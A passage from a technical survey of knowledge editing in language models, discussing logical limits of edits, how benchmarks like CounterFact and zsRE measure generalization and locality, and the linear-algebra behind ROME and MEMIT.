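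The Eiffel Tower edit is non-local. Let $p$ be "Rome is in Italy" and $q$ be "the Eiffel Tower is in France". Assume as part of the logic that a building is in the same country as its city and that nothing is in two countries. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is compatible with $p$, since the tower could have left France, and with $q$, since Rome could be French. But the three statements cannot all be true.

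With an empty anchor, the edit removes "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" but keeps both $p$ and $q$. The edited system then implies that the tower is in both Italy and France, a contradiction from which any statement follows (the principle of explosion).

The max-anchor also keeps $p$ and $q$, because the edit contradicts neither by itself, so this time the contradiction is already inside the boundary. The published proof has a gap here because it assumes that the anchor and the edit are consistent, which they can't be when the edit is non-local. The theorem still holds, since a boundary that contains every proposition can't meet the condition. But such a boundary contradicts every old belief, so the formula removes all of them and $\mathcal{K}'$ shrinks to $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{E})$ instead of exploding. The system would be left with only the fact that the tower is in Rome and whatever follows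 from that alone. The explosion theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the anchor is consistent with the edit.

Liu, Yu and colleagues think that most earlier work assumed an empty anchor and that RippleEdits assumed the max-anchor. The second claim seems a little unfair. To write a Compositionality I question, Cohen and colleagues look up facts about the new object and hold them fixed. For the Eiffel Tower edit, that would mean keeping the fact that Rome is in Italy and giving up the fact that the tower is in France. This is a workable anchor, although they don't state it.

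### Which belief gives way

Keeping a different belief gives the same edit a different scope.

| Question | Before the edit | If Rome stays in Italy | If the tower stays in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | Italy | France |
| Which country is Rome in? | Italy | Italy | France |
| Which country is the Colosseum in? | Italy | Italy | France |
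| Are the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum in the same country? | No | Yes | Yes |

If Rome stays in Italy, the tower's country tests generalization and Rome's country tests locality, but these roles swap if the tower stays in France. An edited model that answered "France" to all three questions about countries would get them all wrong if Rome stays in Italy and all right if the tower stays in France. Unless the request specifies which fact to keep, there is no correct verdict on whether that model generalized badly or damaged other knowledge. A tester could still score the question of whether the tower and Rome are in the same country, because the answer is "yes" on both readings.

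The proof that a valid anchor exists shows how arbitrary the choice can be. It goes through the old beliefs one at a time and keeps each one that is consistent with the edit and with everything kept so far, but logic does not determine the order. When the edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, considering "Rome is in Italy" before "the Eiffel Tower is in France" keeps Rome in Italy and puts the tower there too. The opposite order keeps the tower in France and puts Rome there.

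Most people would keep the belief that Rome is in Italy, because so much else depends on it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that philosophers have studied this kind of preference for decades under the name of belief revision. The classical theory, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, starts from the principle that an agent facing a contradiction should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. That principle would probably favor keeping Rome in Italy, but someone still has to judge which beliefs matter most. Hase and colleagues note that no single theory of how to do so has won acceptance.

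Other edits could be followed by several different changes, none of them obviously the most plausible. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be any of many. The usual datasets make the problem worse by supplying requests such as "The Space Needle is in London" without a source or surrounding conversation to show what the statement is supposed to mean.

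The framework of Liu, Yu and colleagues is awkward for these cases because its consistency condition requires the anchor and the edit together to refute at least one of the two conflicting beliefs. A model edited this way could not remain undecided about both Obama's nationality and Trudeau's, even though that seems the most sensible response to the request.

### From logic to language models

The theorems assume that the model's knowledge is closed, which Liu, Yu and colleagues admit may be only approximately true. Their definition of knowing makes closure hard to achieve. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a model knows two unrelated facts if it gives each a probability of 0.9. The probability that both are true is 0.81, so the model does not know the two together. Even a perfectly rational agent with degrees of belief would not be closed in this sense, and the proofs depend on combining separate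 beliefs into one.

Real models can miss even simple inferences. Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sentences, some of which stated that another sentence was true or false. In one of their examples, an edit taught the model a new fact about where someone had studied, but the model did not accept the statement that this fact was true. A model that misses such a simple inference won't infer everything from one contradiction.

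Liu, Yu and colleagues have no complete set of deduction rules, so they use a language model to judge what follows from what. A proposition belongs to the closure of $\mathcal{K}$ if the judging model, given $\mathcal{K}$ in its prompt, assigns the answer a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. A different judging model could therefore produce a different editing boundary for the same edit and anchor. These objections make the explosion a less reliable prediction of how edited models behave, but the three statements about the tower still conflict, whatever a model believes or deduces.

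Liu, Yu and colleagues edited language models with statements of the form "A is located near to B", where A and B were cities in different countries. They expected a model to become less certain about A's country, rather than to assert everything. A model can't give both "Italy" and "France" a probability above one half, so they predicted that both would fall below that threshold. To test this, they asked which country A was in and compared the probability of the model's top answer with and without the edit. Certainty fell, and it appeared to fall further in models that were better at reasoning.

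This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experimenters put the edit only in the prompt and never changed the weights, so the result concerns how models read a surprising sentence. The baseline prompts had no extra sentence, so some of the drop may come from mentioning a foreign city. Two cities can also be close together on opposite sides of a border, which makes the contradiction milder than the one in the theorems.

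### Describing an event

Liu, Yu and colleagues propose replacing the bare fact with a description of an event that would make it true. Suppose the request read, "In 2030, engineers took the Eiffel Tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome, the capital of Italy." Then Rome is still in Italy, and the tower is no longer in France. The Louvre has not moved, so it is no longer near the tower. The original request left that question open.

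Their benchmark, EvEdit, starts from CounterFact's 21,918 false facts. GPT-3.5 discarded those that no future event could make true and wrote an event for each of the remaining 15,157. In one event, the musician Toko Yasuda, a professional violinist until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. For 500 of the events, GPT-3.5 also wrote five questions with answers, including one question that the event must not settle. For example, the event about Yasuda doesn't settle "How many hours did Toko Yasuda practice the piano every day?", so the right answer is "I don't know".

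An unedited model gave more certain answers overall when the prompt contained the event than when it contained only the bare fact. The questions came from the events, which gives the events an advantage, but the result held when GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from the bare facts. Certainty is an odd measure of success here, though, because a model can be certain and wrong, and it ought to be uncertain on the undecided questions.

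Existing weight editors did badly on the benchmark. They accept only triples, so Liu, Yu and colleagues split each event into several triples. On a scale from 0 to 1 for consistency with the event, an unedited LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 0.35 on the questions with known answers, and MEMIT and ROME scored within 0.01 of that. Putting the event in the prompt gave a score of 0.74, but this fell to 0.50 when the prompt held 59 events.

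Self-Edit, a method that Liu, Yu and colleagues designed for this task, scored 0.52 both with one event and with 59. The model writes questions about an event and answers them with the event in its prompt. It is then trained to recite the event before answering, without the event in the prompt.

Self-Edit often failed to recognize when an event left a question undecided. On undecided questions it had a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.30, so it missed about two thirds of them, and most of its "I don't know" answers were to questions that had an answer. One reason may be that training on made-up answers teaches the model to invent consequences. In one of the paper's training examples, the model generated a question about how long Yasuda had played the violin professionally and answered "10 years", a figure that appears nowhere in the event.

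Events also suit some edits better than others. A change of prime minister is an event, but if a model gives the wrong capital for Namibia, the edit corrects an error and there is no event to describe. For a correction, the request could instead list the facts that have to stay fixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues mentioned this alternative but did not try it.

Others have also explored richer requests. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) made a similar proposal in the same year, arguing that one event can update several facts at once. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) train a model on a story that explains how each new fact came about, together with questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. Their method did better on questions that depend on the edit than the methods they compared it with, but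 the closest of those was trained on different questions, so the gain can't be credited to the stories.

An edit can fail even when the request determines every answer. Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects their probable occupation. They gave each edit a stated weight of evidence, so they could calculate exactly how probable every other fact should become. They then fine-tuned an 83-million-parameter model on each new fact. In cases where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a second question about the same person, the model always gave the new fact but answered the second question correctly only 1% of the time. Larger models might do better, but in this experiment the request was clear, so the failure came from the model or the editing method.

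## How generalization and locality are measured, and how the measures mislead

Researchers test each edit on a short list of prompts, which most papers take from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. The choice of prompts and the rule for scoring answers can distort the measured relation between generalization and locality. A test that misses real damage hides a trade-off, because a method that spreads edits widely then seems to do no damage. A test can also show a trade-off that doesn't exist, for instance by counting harmless changes as damage or by giving a high locality score to a method that barely edits at all.

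### Random questions in zsRE

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a 2017 collection of factual questions and answers that De Cao and colleagues were the first to use for editing. Each record supplies an edit request, a paraphrase and an unrelated question. According to Meng and colleagues, the paraphrases come from the original dataset, and Mitchell and colleagues added the unrelated question by picking another record at random. One such question is "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", with the reference answer "Hugo Weaving".

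The usual score for each prompt is the edited model's accuracy against the answer in the dataset. Accuracy on the request is called efficacy or reliability, accuracy on the paraphrase is called generalization, and accuracy on the unrelated question is called locality. The new answers are not deliberately false, so a model may already know some of them. GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on the requests before any edit.

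The locality score hardly changes when a model is edited. Meng and colleagues tested seven editors on GPT-2 XL, and every locality score was between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. De Cao and colleagues' editor scored 24.9%, so by this measure it slightly improved the model's other knowledge.

### Neighbouring subjects in CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to make these tests harder. Its records come from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written templates for each relation. A template is a sentence with a gap for the subject, such as "___ plays the sport of".

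For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, one template supplies the wording of the edit request. The false new object, such as Rome, comes from other ParaRel facts with the same relation. Two more templates, filled in with the same subject, supply the paraphrases. A Wikidata query finds other things in Paris, such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, and ten prompts about them make up the locality test.

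Scoring compares only the probabilities $P$ that the edited model assigns to two answers, the original object $o^c$ and the new object $o^*$.

- The efficacy score (ES) is the share of edit requests for which $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$.
- The paraphrase score (PS) is the share of paraphrases for which $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$.
- The neighbourhood score (NS) is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$.

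The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/\text{ES} + 1/\text{PS} + 1/\text{NS}}.$$

Here is an item in the style of CounterFact, with invented probabilities and three neighbour prompts instead of ten.

| Prompt | Type | P(Paris) | P(Rome) | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Edit request | 0.02 | 0.90 | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower can be found in | Paraphrase | 0.10 | 0.70 | Yes |
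| The location of the Eiffel Tower is | Paraphrase | 0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| The Louvre is in | Neighbour | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Notre-Dame can be found in | Neighbour | 0.30 | 0.45 | No |
| The location of the Champs-Élysées is | Neighbour | 0.04 | 0.03 | Yes |

The efficacy score is 100%, the paraphrase score 50% and the neighbourhood score 67%, so the harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.5), or 67%. In practice, researchers average each score over thousands of records before combining them. The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. Unrestricted fine-tuning of GPT-J did well on everything except neighbouring subjects. The ordinary average of its three scores is 69%, but the harmonic mean is 25.5%, barely above the unedited model's 23.6%.

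The last pass in the table is lenient because the score counts only Paris and Rome. For the Champs-Élysées, the model gives 0.93 of its probability to other answers, and the prompt would pass even if most of that went to "Italy".

Testing on neighbouring subjects revealed damage that testing on random questions had missed. De Cao and colleagues' editor, which had seemed harmless on zsRE, cut GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 30.9%.

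The paraphrase and neighbourhood scores make the same comparison in opposite directions. Suppose an edit made the model rate Rome as more likely than Paris on 80% of prompts, whichever building they mentioned. The paraphrase score would be 80% and the neighbourhood score 20%. If an edit does not distinguish between subjects, the two scores always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

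Some early editors nearly did this. On GPT-2 XL, MEND raised the paraphrase score by 40.7 points and lowered the neighbourhood score by 40.2. Its two scores added up to 103.3, against 102.8 for the unedited model. ROME's added up to 171.8, so on these prompts it distinguished the edited subject from its neighbours far better than MEND did.

### A reminder of the edit

ROME's advantage shrank when Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues stated the edit before each neighbour prompt. One prompt in the style of their benchmark, CounterFact+, is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The added sentence has no bearing on Montesquieu, so the right answer is still French. They made one edit at a time and measured these neighbourhood scores:

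| | GPT-2 XL, original prompts | GPT-2 XL, with the edit stated | GPT-J, original prompts | GPT-J, with the edit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |

The unedited GPT-J loses 20 points too, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. Part of each drop therefore comes from the prompt, not the edit. But GPT-J loses 46 points when edited with ROME and 42 with MEMIT, compared with only 25 with constrained fine-tuning.

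This may happen because, in the key-value account of recall, Darrieux's name produces the edited key, so the edited matrix returns a value that favours "English". Attention in later layers may then carry that value to the end of the prompt, even though the question is about someone else.

The neighbourhood score covers only two answers, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' next-token probabilities, summed over the whole vocabulary. On GPT-J, stating the edit multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but only 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. The published values are around 0.00001, which is far too small for a sum over the vocabulary given how much the scores changed. They may be averages per vocabulary entry, in which case the ratios still hold.

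CounterFact+ shows how a test can hide a trade-off between generalization and locality. With the original prompts, ROME and constrained fine-tuning both have a neighbourhood score of 79% on GPT-J. ROME's paraphrase score was about twice as high in Meng and colleagues' tests, so it seemed to generalize more widely with no loss of locality. When the edit is stated before each neighbourhood prompt, as in CounterFact+, ROME's neighbourhood score is 21 points lower than constrained fine-tuning's.

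### Teacher forcing and other help with the answer

Many answers contain several tokens, and the model predicts each one from those before it. With teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens instead of the model's own. For example, the right answer might be "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" when the edited model would write "Illinois Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, the model gets the first token wrong, but once the evaluator supplies "Massachusetts", it easily predicts the other three. The model therefore scores 75%, even though it would have named the wrong university on its own.

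In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scoring method affects reported success. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and edited models only on questions the models had answered wrongly. The edited models then had to answer without help, as they would for a user. Six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the answers on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% under the scoring that editing papers normally use.

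The new questions were not the main reason for the fall. Averaged over three models, reliability also fell under the stricter evaluation, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

The usual evaluation helps the model in four ways, which Yang and colleagues removed one at a time, testing Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. They added an instruction before the question, stopped using teacher forcing, had a second language model grade the answers instead of counting matching tokens, and let the edited model end its own answers. Each column below includes the changes from the columns before it.

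| Method | Usual scoring | Instruction added | No teacher forcing | Judged by a model | Stops by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered scores by 8 to 14 points for fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT, and by considerably more for WISE and GRACE, which both keep edits outside the model's main weights. Without the instruction added to the prompt, the drop was less than 4 points for every method except WISE.

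Letting the model generate until it stops on its own lowered the score of every method except GRACE by more than removing teacher forcing did. Under the usual scoring, evaluators cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so any text after that point isn't scored. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model began with the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The judging model also had instructions to reject answers that merely repeated themselves. Some of the final drop therefore comes from models that had the new fact but failed to stop after giving it.

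These habits inflate generalization and locality as well as reliability. Average generalization on zsRE fell from 79.2% to 40.0% under the stricter evaluation. For single edits to Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning's locality on zsRE fell from 95.3% to 59.7%, and ROME's locality on CounterFact fell from 93.1% to 84.5%. If both scores are near their maximum, a table of results will show no trade-off, even if there is one.

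The scoring rule can also change which method looks best. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) applied several rules to the same CounterFact prompts, with 16 edits to GPT-J at a time. MEMIT came first of four editors under CounterFact's own rule, which compares two answers. It scored 86.6%, ahead of putting the new facts in the prompt, which scored 79.4%. When the score was the share of answer tokens that the model ranked first, MEMIT came last with 31.2%, and putting the facts in the prompt came first with 39.1%.

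Searching the model's own text for the right answer avoids teacher forcing but can produce false matches. One prompt that Pohl and colleagues examined was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in". The model generated several sentences about the Italian parliament and then mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The answer was counted as correct because the text contained "Rome". Such accidental matches become more likely as the text gets longer.

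### Locality without reference answers

Many locality scores compare the edited model's answers with a dataset's reference answers, which is valid only if the unedited model already agreed with the dataset. Liu and colleagues tested whether it did in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 zsRE locality questions and used another language model to compare its replies with the reference answers. Only 33% of the replies agreed, and on CounterFact 51% did.

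Even when Llama agreed with zsRE, it almost never used the same words, and only 0.5% of its answers matched exactly. Token accuracy with teacher forcing was 40.6% on the questions where Llama agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on those where it didn't. Because this score barely depends on whether the model knows the answer, it is a poor way to tell whether an edit destroyed that knowledge.

Liu and colleagues therefore compare the edited model with the unedited one and use no reference answers. Besides the KL divergence, they use top-$k$ overlap. Let $S_k(q, \theta)$ be the $k$ most probable next tokens after question $q$ for the unedited model, and $S_k(q, \theta^*)$ the same for the edited model. Then

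$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}.$$

Suppose the unedited model's five most probable continuations of "The Louvre is in" are "Paris", "the", "France", "central" and "a". If "Rome" and "Italy" replace "France" and "central" after the edit, three of the five remain, so top-5 overlap is 60%. Top-1 overlap is 100% if "Paris" is still first and 0% otherwise.

To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues varied how strongly MEMIT protects other knowledge by changing $\lambda$, the weight its objective gives to a penalty for disturbing a sample of other facts. For each of five values of $\lambda$, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama at once and tested prompts about neighbouring subjects.

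| $\lambda$ | Exact match | Neighbourhood score | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The two older scores, exact match and the neighbourhood score, varied by about 2.5% of their possible range, while top-1 overlap varied by about 26%. These figures include the unedited model, whose overlap with itself is always 100%. Among the edited models alone, top-1 overlap still varied by 21.3 points and the neighbourhood score by only 2.6. At the usual setting, the neighbourhood score had fallen by less than 2 points, but the model's most likely token had changed on almost a quarter of the prompts.

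The contrast was weaker on other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the neighbourhood score moved by 17.3 points, which is easy to notice, and top-1 overlap moved by 46.2. Even on Llama, the neighbourhood score ranked the settings in nearly the same order as the amount of disturbance, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The correlation was 1.00 for top-1 overlap but only 0.20 for exact match. The published sweep has no generalization scores, so it shows that the older scores can miss damage but not how much generalization was gained in exchange.

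Liu and colleagues then compared ten editing methods on Llama, again with 2,000 edits at once. Eight were MEMIT and related methods. The other two were RLEdit, a trained editor network, and WISE, which sends each query to either the original weights or an edited copy.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact neighbourhood score | CounterFact top-1 overlap | zsRE token accuracy | zsRE top-1 overlap |
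|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6% | 10.5% | 89.3% | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| WISE | 18.0% | 11.8% | 83.4% | 97.7% | 39.3% | 53.1% |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 51.5% | 49.2% | 2.6% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 80.3% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| NAMET | 97.4% | 80.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| PRUNE | 97.5% | 80.2% | 87.8% | 76.8% | 43.3% | 46.2% |
| RECT | 96.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
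| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| EMMET | 99.8% | 89.7% | 87.3% | 74.4% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| AdaEdit | 99.0% | 91.6% | 84.1% | 62.4% | 48.0% | 13.8% |
| PMET | 99.2% | 92.3% | 83.9% | 61.2% | 47.8% | 13.1% |

In the most striking case, a model edited with RLEdit had a token accuracy on zsRE less than 2 points below the unedited model's, but its most probable token matched the unedited model's on fewer than 2% of the questions.

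If locality is a stable property of a method, a good measure should rank the methods in much the same order on both datasets. The average rank agreement between the datasets was 0.10 for the older measures and 0.82 for the new ones (KL divergence and overlap). The new measures were also more consistent on the other two models, with agreement of 0.62 against 0.11 on GPT-2 XL and 0.72 against −0.18 on Qwen.

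The comparison is a little unfair to the older measures. One of them used the neighbourhood score on CounterFact but token accuracy on zsRE, so its rankings on the two datasets could disagree just because the scores measure different things. Exact match is the same measure on both datasets, and its rankings had an agreement of 0.28 on Llama. MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT are also nearly tied throughout, so their relative order means little.

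Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures use only the model's probabilities at the end of the question, so they miss differences that appear later in an answer and don't account for other valid ways to continue. They also acknowledge that the strength of MEMIT's penalty is an imperfect standard for judging a locality score, because it doesn't by itself determine how much other knowledge survives. They avoided the newest models, which may have seen the test data in training, and didn't study edits made one after another.

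### Choosing between the old answer and the new

Generalization scores can miss failures too, because paraphrases usually have the same form as the edit request. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested edited models with multiple-choice questions instead. The options were the model's old answer, the new answer and, in one version, "uncertain". They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer if asked directly but doesn't select it when the old one is also an option. In their example, an edited model correctly writes that Superman belongs to the DC Universe, but chooses its original answer, "New Gods", when given both options.

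Each of three methods made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of edit requests for which the model produced or chose the new answer. Drift is the average change in the log-probability of the model's old answers to unrelated questions.

| Method | Exact match, teacher forcing | Exact match, no teacher forcing | Multiple choice | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% | – |
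| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 6.32 |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% | 4.71 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% | 2.46 |

With teacher forcing, all three methods looked successful. In multiple choice, RLEdit and UltraEdit were only 8.2 and 3.6 points ahead of the unedited model. Differences that small may mean nothing, because the unedited model's average ranged from 38% to 51% when the options were reordered or "uncertain" was added as an option. When the unedited model was given a passage supporting the new answer, it chose that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than any edited model did without a passage.

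Gu and colleagues conclude that the edits left the model's underlying memory largely unchanged. A simpler reading is that the edits failed to generalize. A multiple-choice question tests the same fact as the edit request, so it belongs in the equivalence neighbourhood even though standard paraphrases don't cover it. The model may have stored the new fact and still picked "New Gods", since listing an answer among the options can make it more probable.

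On either reading, the test shows a trade-off that the usual scores hide. AlphaEdit changed the model's choices and disturbed unrelated answers the most, and UltraEdit did both the least. But this comparison covers only three methods, and the pattern was different on Qwen2.5-7B. There, RLEdit had less drift than UltraEdit (4.74 versus 11.40) and produced the new answer more often without teacher forcing (42.9% of the time versus 23.3%).

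### Trade-offs that come from the test

A model that an edit fails to change gives the same answers as before, so the standard formula gives it perfect locality. WISE came close to this on CounterFact. Its efficacy was 18.0%, compared with 7.6% before any edit, and its generalization was hardly above the unedited model's. Its top-1 overlap was 97.7%, by far the highest of the ten methods, because it left most of the facts unedited. Plotting WISE next to MEMIT would therefore wrongly suggest that high locality requires low generalization. The harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and the neighbourhood score is only about 20% for WISE, which guards against this mistake.

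In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat such locality results as invalid. One of their examples is Knowledge Neurons, an early method that edits individual units in the MLPs. On GPT-J it preserved 80.2% of answers about other attributes of the edited subject, compared with 37.4% for ROME. But after these edits the model gave the new answer to only 18.1% of the edit requests, down from 21.5% before editing. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GRACE scored 100% on locality for every model and dataset, but its reliability on Llama-3-8B was under 4% when the model had to answer without help.

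A failed edit can still change the model's output on unrelated questions, so low efficacy doesn't guarantee a high locality score. On zsRE, WISE raised efficacy only from 38.1% to 40.6%, but it changed the model's top-ranked token on nearly half of the locality questions.

Overlap scores can also create an apparent trade-off by counting a change of style as damage. Suppose a model used to begin its reply about *Hacksaw Ridge* with "The" and now begins with "Hugo". Top-1 overlap for that question falls to 0%, even if the answer is no less accurate. This may explain part of the zsRE results, where AdaEdit and PMET had overlaps of only 13.8% and 13.1% but the highest token accuracy. Under AdaEdit, exact matches with the reference answers rose from 0.2% to 10.0%. Perhaps 2,000 edits with short answers trained the model to answer other questions briefly. A method that instills this style more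 thoroughly will score higher on paraphrases and lower on overlap, even if it damages no facts.

Comparing only methods that edit successfully removes the first of these distortions. Eight of the ten methods on Llama had an efficacy above 95% on CounterFact. Among these, methods with higher generalization still tended to have lower overlap, but how much lower varied widely. EMMET's generalization was 9.4 points higher than MEMIT's, and its top-1 overlap was 2.4 points lower. PMET's generalization was only 2.6 points higher than EMMET's, but its overlap was 13.2 points lower. AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT on both measures.

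## How similarity between stored facts limits a weight edit

Most of the methods in that comparison change the same kind of weight matrix, using variants of one formula. The formula shows that an edit spreads because other keys, such as the Louvre's, resemble the edited one. A method's control over where the edit spreads also depends on how close that resemblance is.

### The share of an edit that reaches another key

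Meng and colleagues treat the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a linear memory. Let the columns of $K$ be the stored keys and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit between them, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. Given the edited subject's key $k_e$ and a new value $v_e$, it looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

$$\min \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_e = v_e.$$

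Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, set out the solution step by step. Write $C = KK^T$, and introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat{W}C = VK^T + \Lambda k_e^T$. Subtracting $WC = VK^T$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_e^T$, and the constraint then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{\delta\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}, \qquad \delta = v_e - Wk_e.$$

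The vector $\delta$ is the difference between the value the model should recall and the value it recalls now. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. They also average $k_e$ over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still starts from the same keys and values.

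Applying the new matrix to any other key $k_j$ shows how far the edit spreads:

$$(\hat{W} - W)k_j = p(k_e, k_j)\,\delta, \qquad p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}.$$

The interference share $p$ is the fraction of the value change that reaches $k_j$. It should ideally be near 1 for a paraphrase of the edit request and near 0 for a neighbouring subject. However, ROME has no information about which keys belong to paraphrases, and its objective penalizes every change to a stored value, including changes at those keys. An edit therefore generalizes to paraphrases through the same interference that harms locality.

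ROME gives the edited key its new value using the change to $W$ that causes the smallest total squared disturbance to the stored values. Any adjustment that strengthens the edit's effect on paraphrases must increase that total.

### MEMIT's preservation weight

ROME inserts one value exactly. MEMIT inserts many values approximately, by adding the errors on the new key-value pairs to the errors on the stored ones and minimizing the sum. For a batch of new keys $K_1$ with values $V_1$, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* derives the change

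$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T].$$

$R$ holds the value changes, and $\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$ is an average over keys from a sample of text. Liu, Xu and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the preservation weight, to compare locality measures.

For a batch of one, the formula gives the edited key a fraction $a/(1+a)$ of the intended value change, where $a = k_e^T C_0^{-1} k_e$ shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. Every other key receives its share $p$ times that fraction. With $a = 4$, the edited key gets 80% of the change, while keys with $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.5$ get 48% and 40%. Quadrupling $\lambda$ reduces $a$ to 1 and these figures to 50%, 30% and 25%.

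The preservation weight therefore controls how strong a single edit is, but not which prompts it affects. Raising the weight reduces the edit's unwanted effect on the Louvre and its intended effect on paraphrases by the same proportion. In larger batches, the edited keys also interact with one another, so the two reductions are no longer exactly proportional.

### A worked example

The shares are easier to picture after whitening, which multiplies every key by $C^{-1/2}$ so that the keys vary equally in all directions. Then $p$ is the inner product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the edited one. If both have length 1, $p$ is the cosine of the angle between them.

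Suppose that whitened keys have only three coordinates and that each key has length 1. In this invented example, the edit request has the key (1, 0, 0), a paraphrase has (0.6, 0.8, 0), the Louvre has (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) and Notre-Dame has (0, 0, 1). An update that writes the tower's value change also has a vector of three numbers, and the share of the change that reaches a key is the key's inner product with that vector. The norm in the last column is the update vector's length.

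| Update | Edit request | Paraphrase | Louvre | Notre-Dame | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ROME: (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase forced to 1: (1, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Louvre protected too: (1, 0.5, −1.06) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.06 | 1.54 |
| Both museum and cathedral protected, paraphrase ignored: (1, −1, 0) | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

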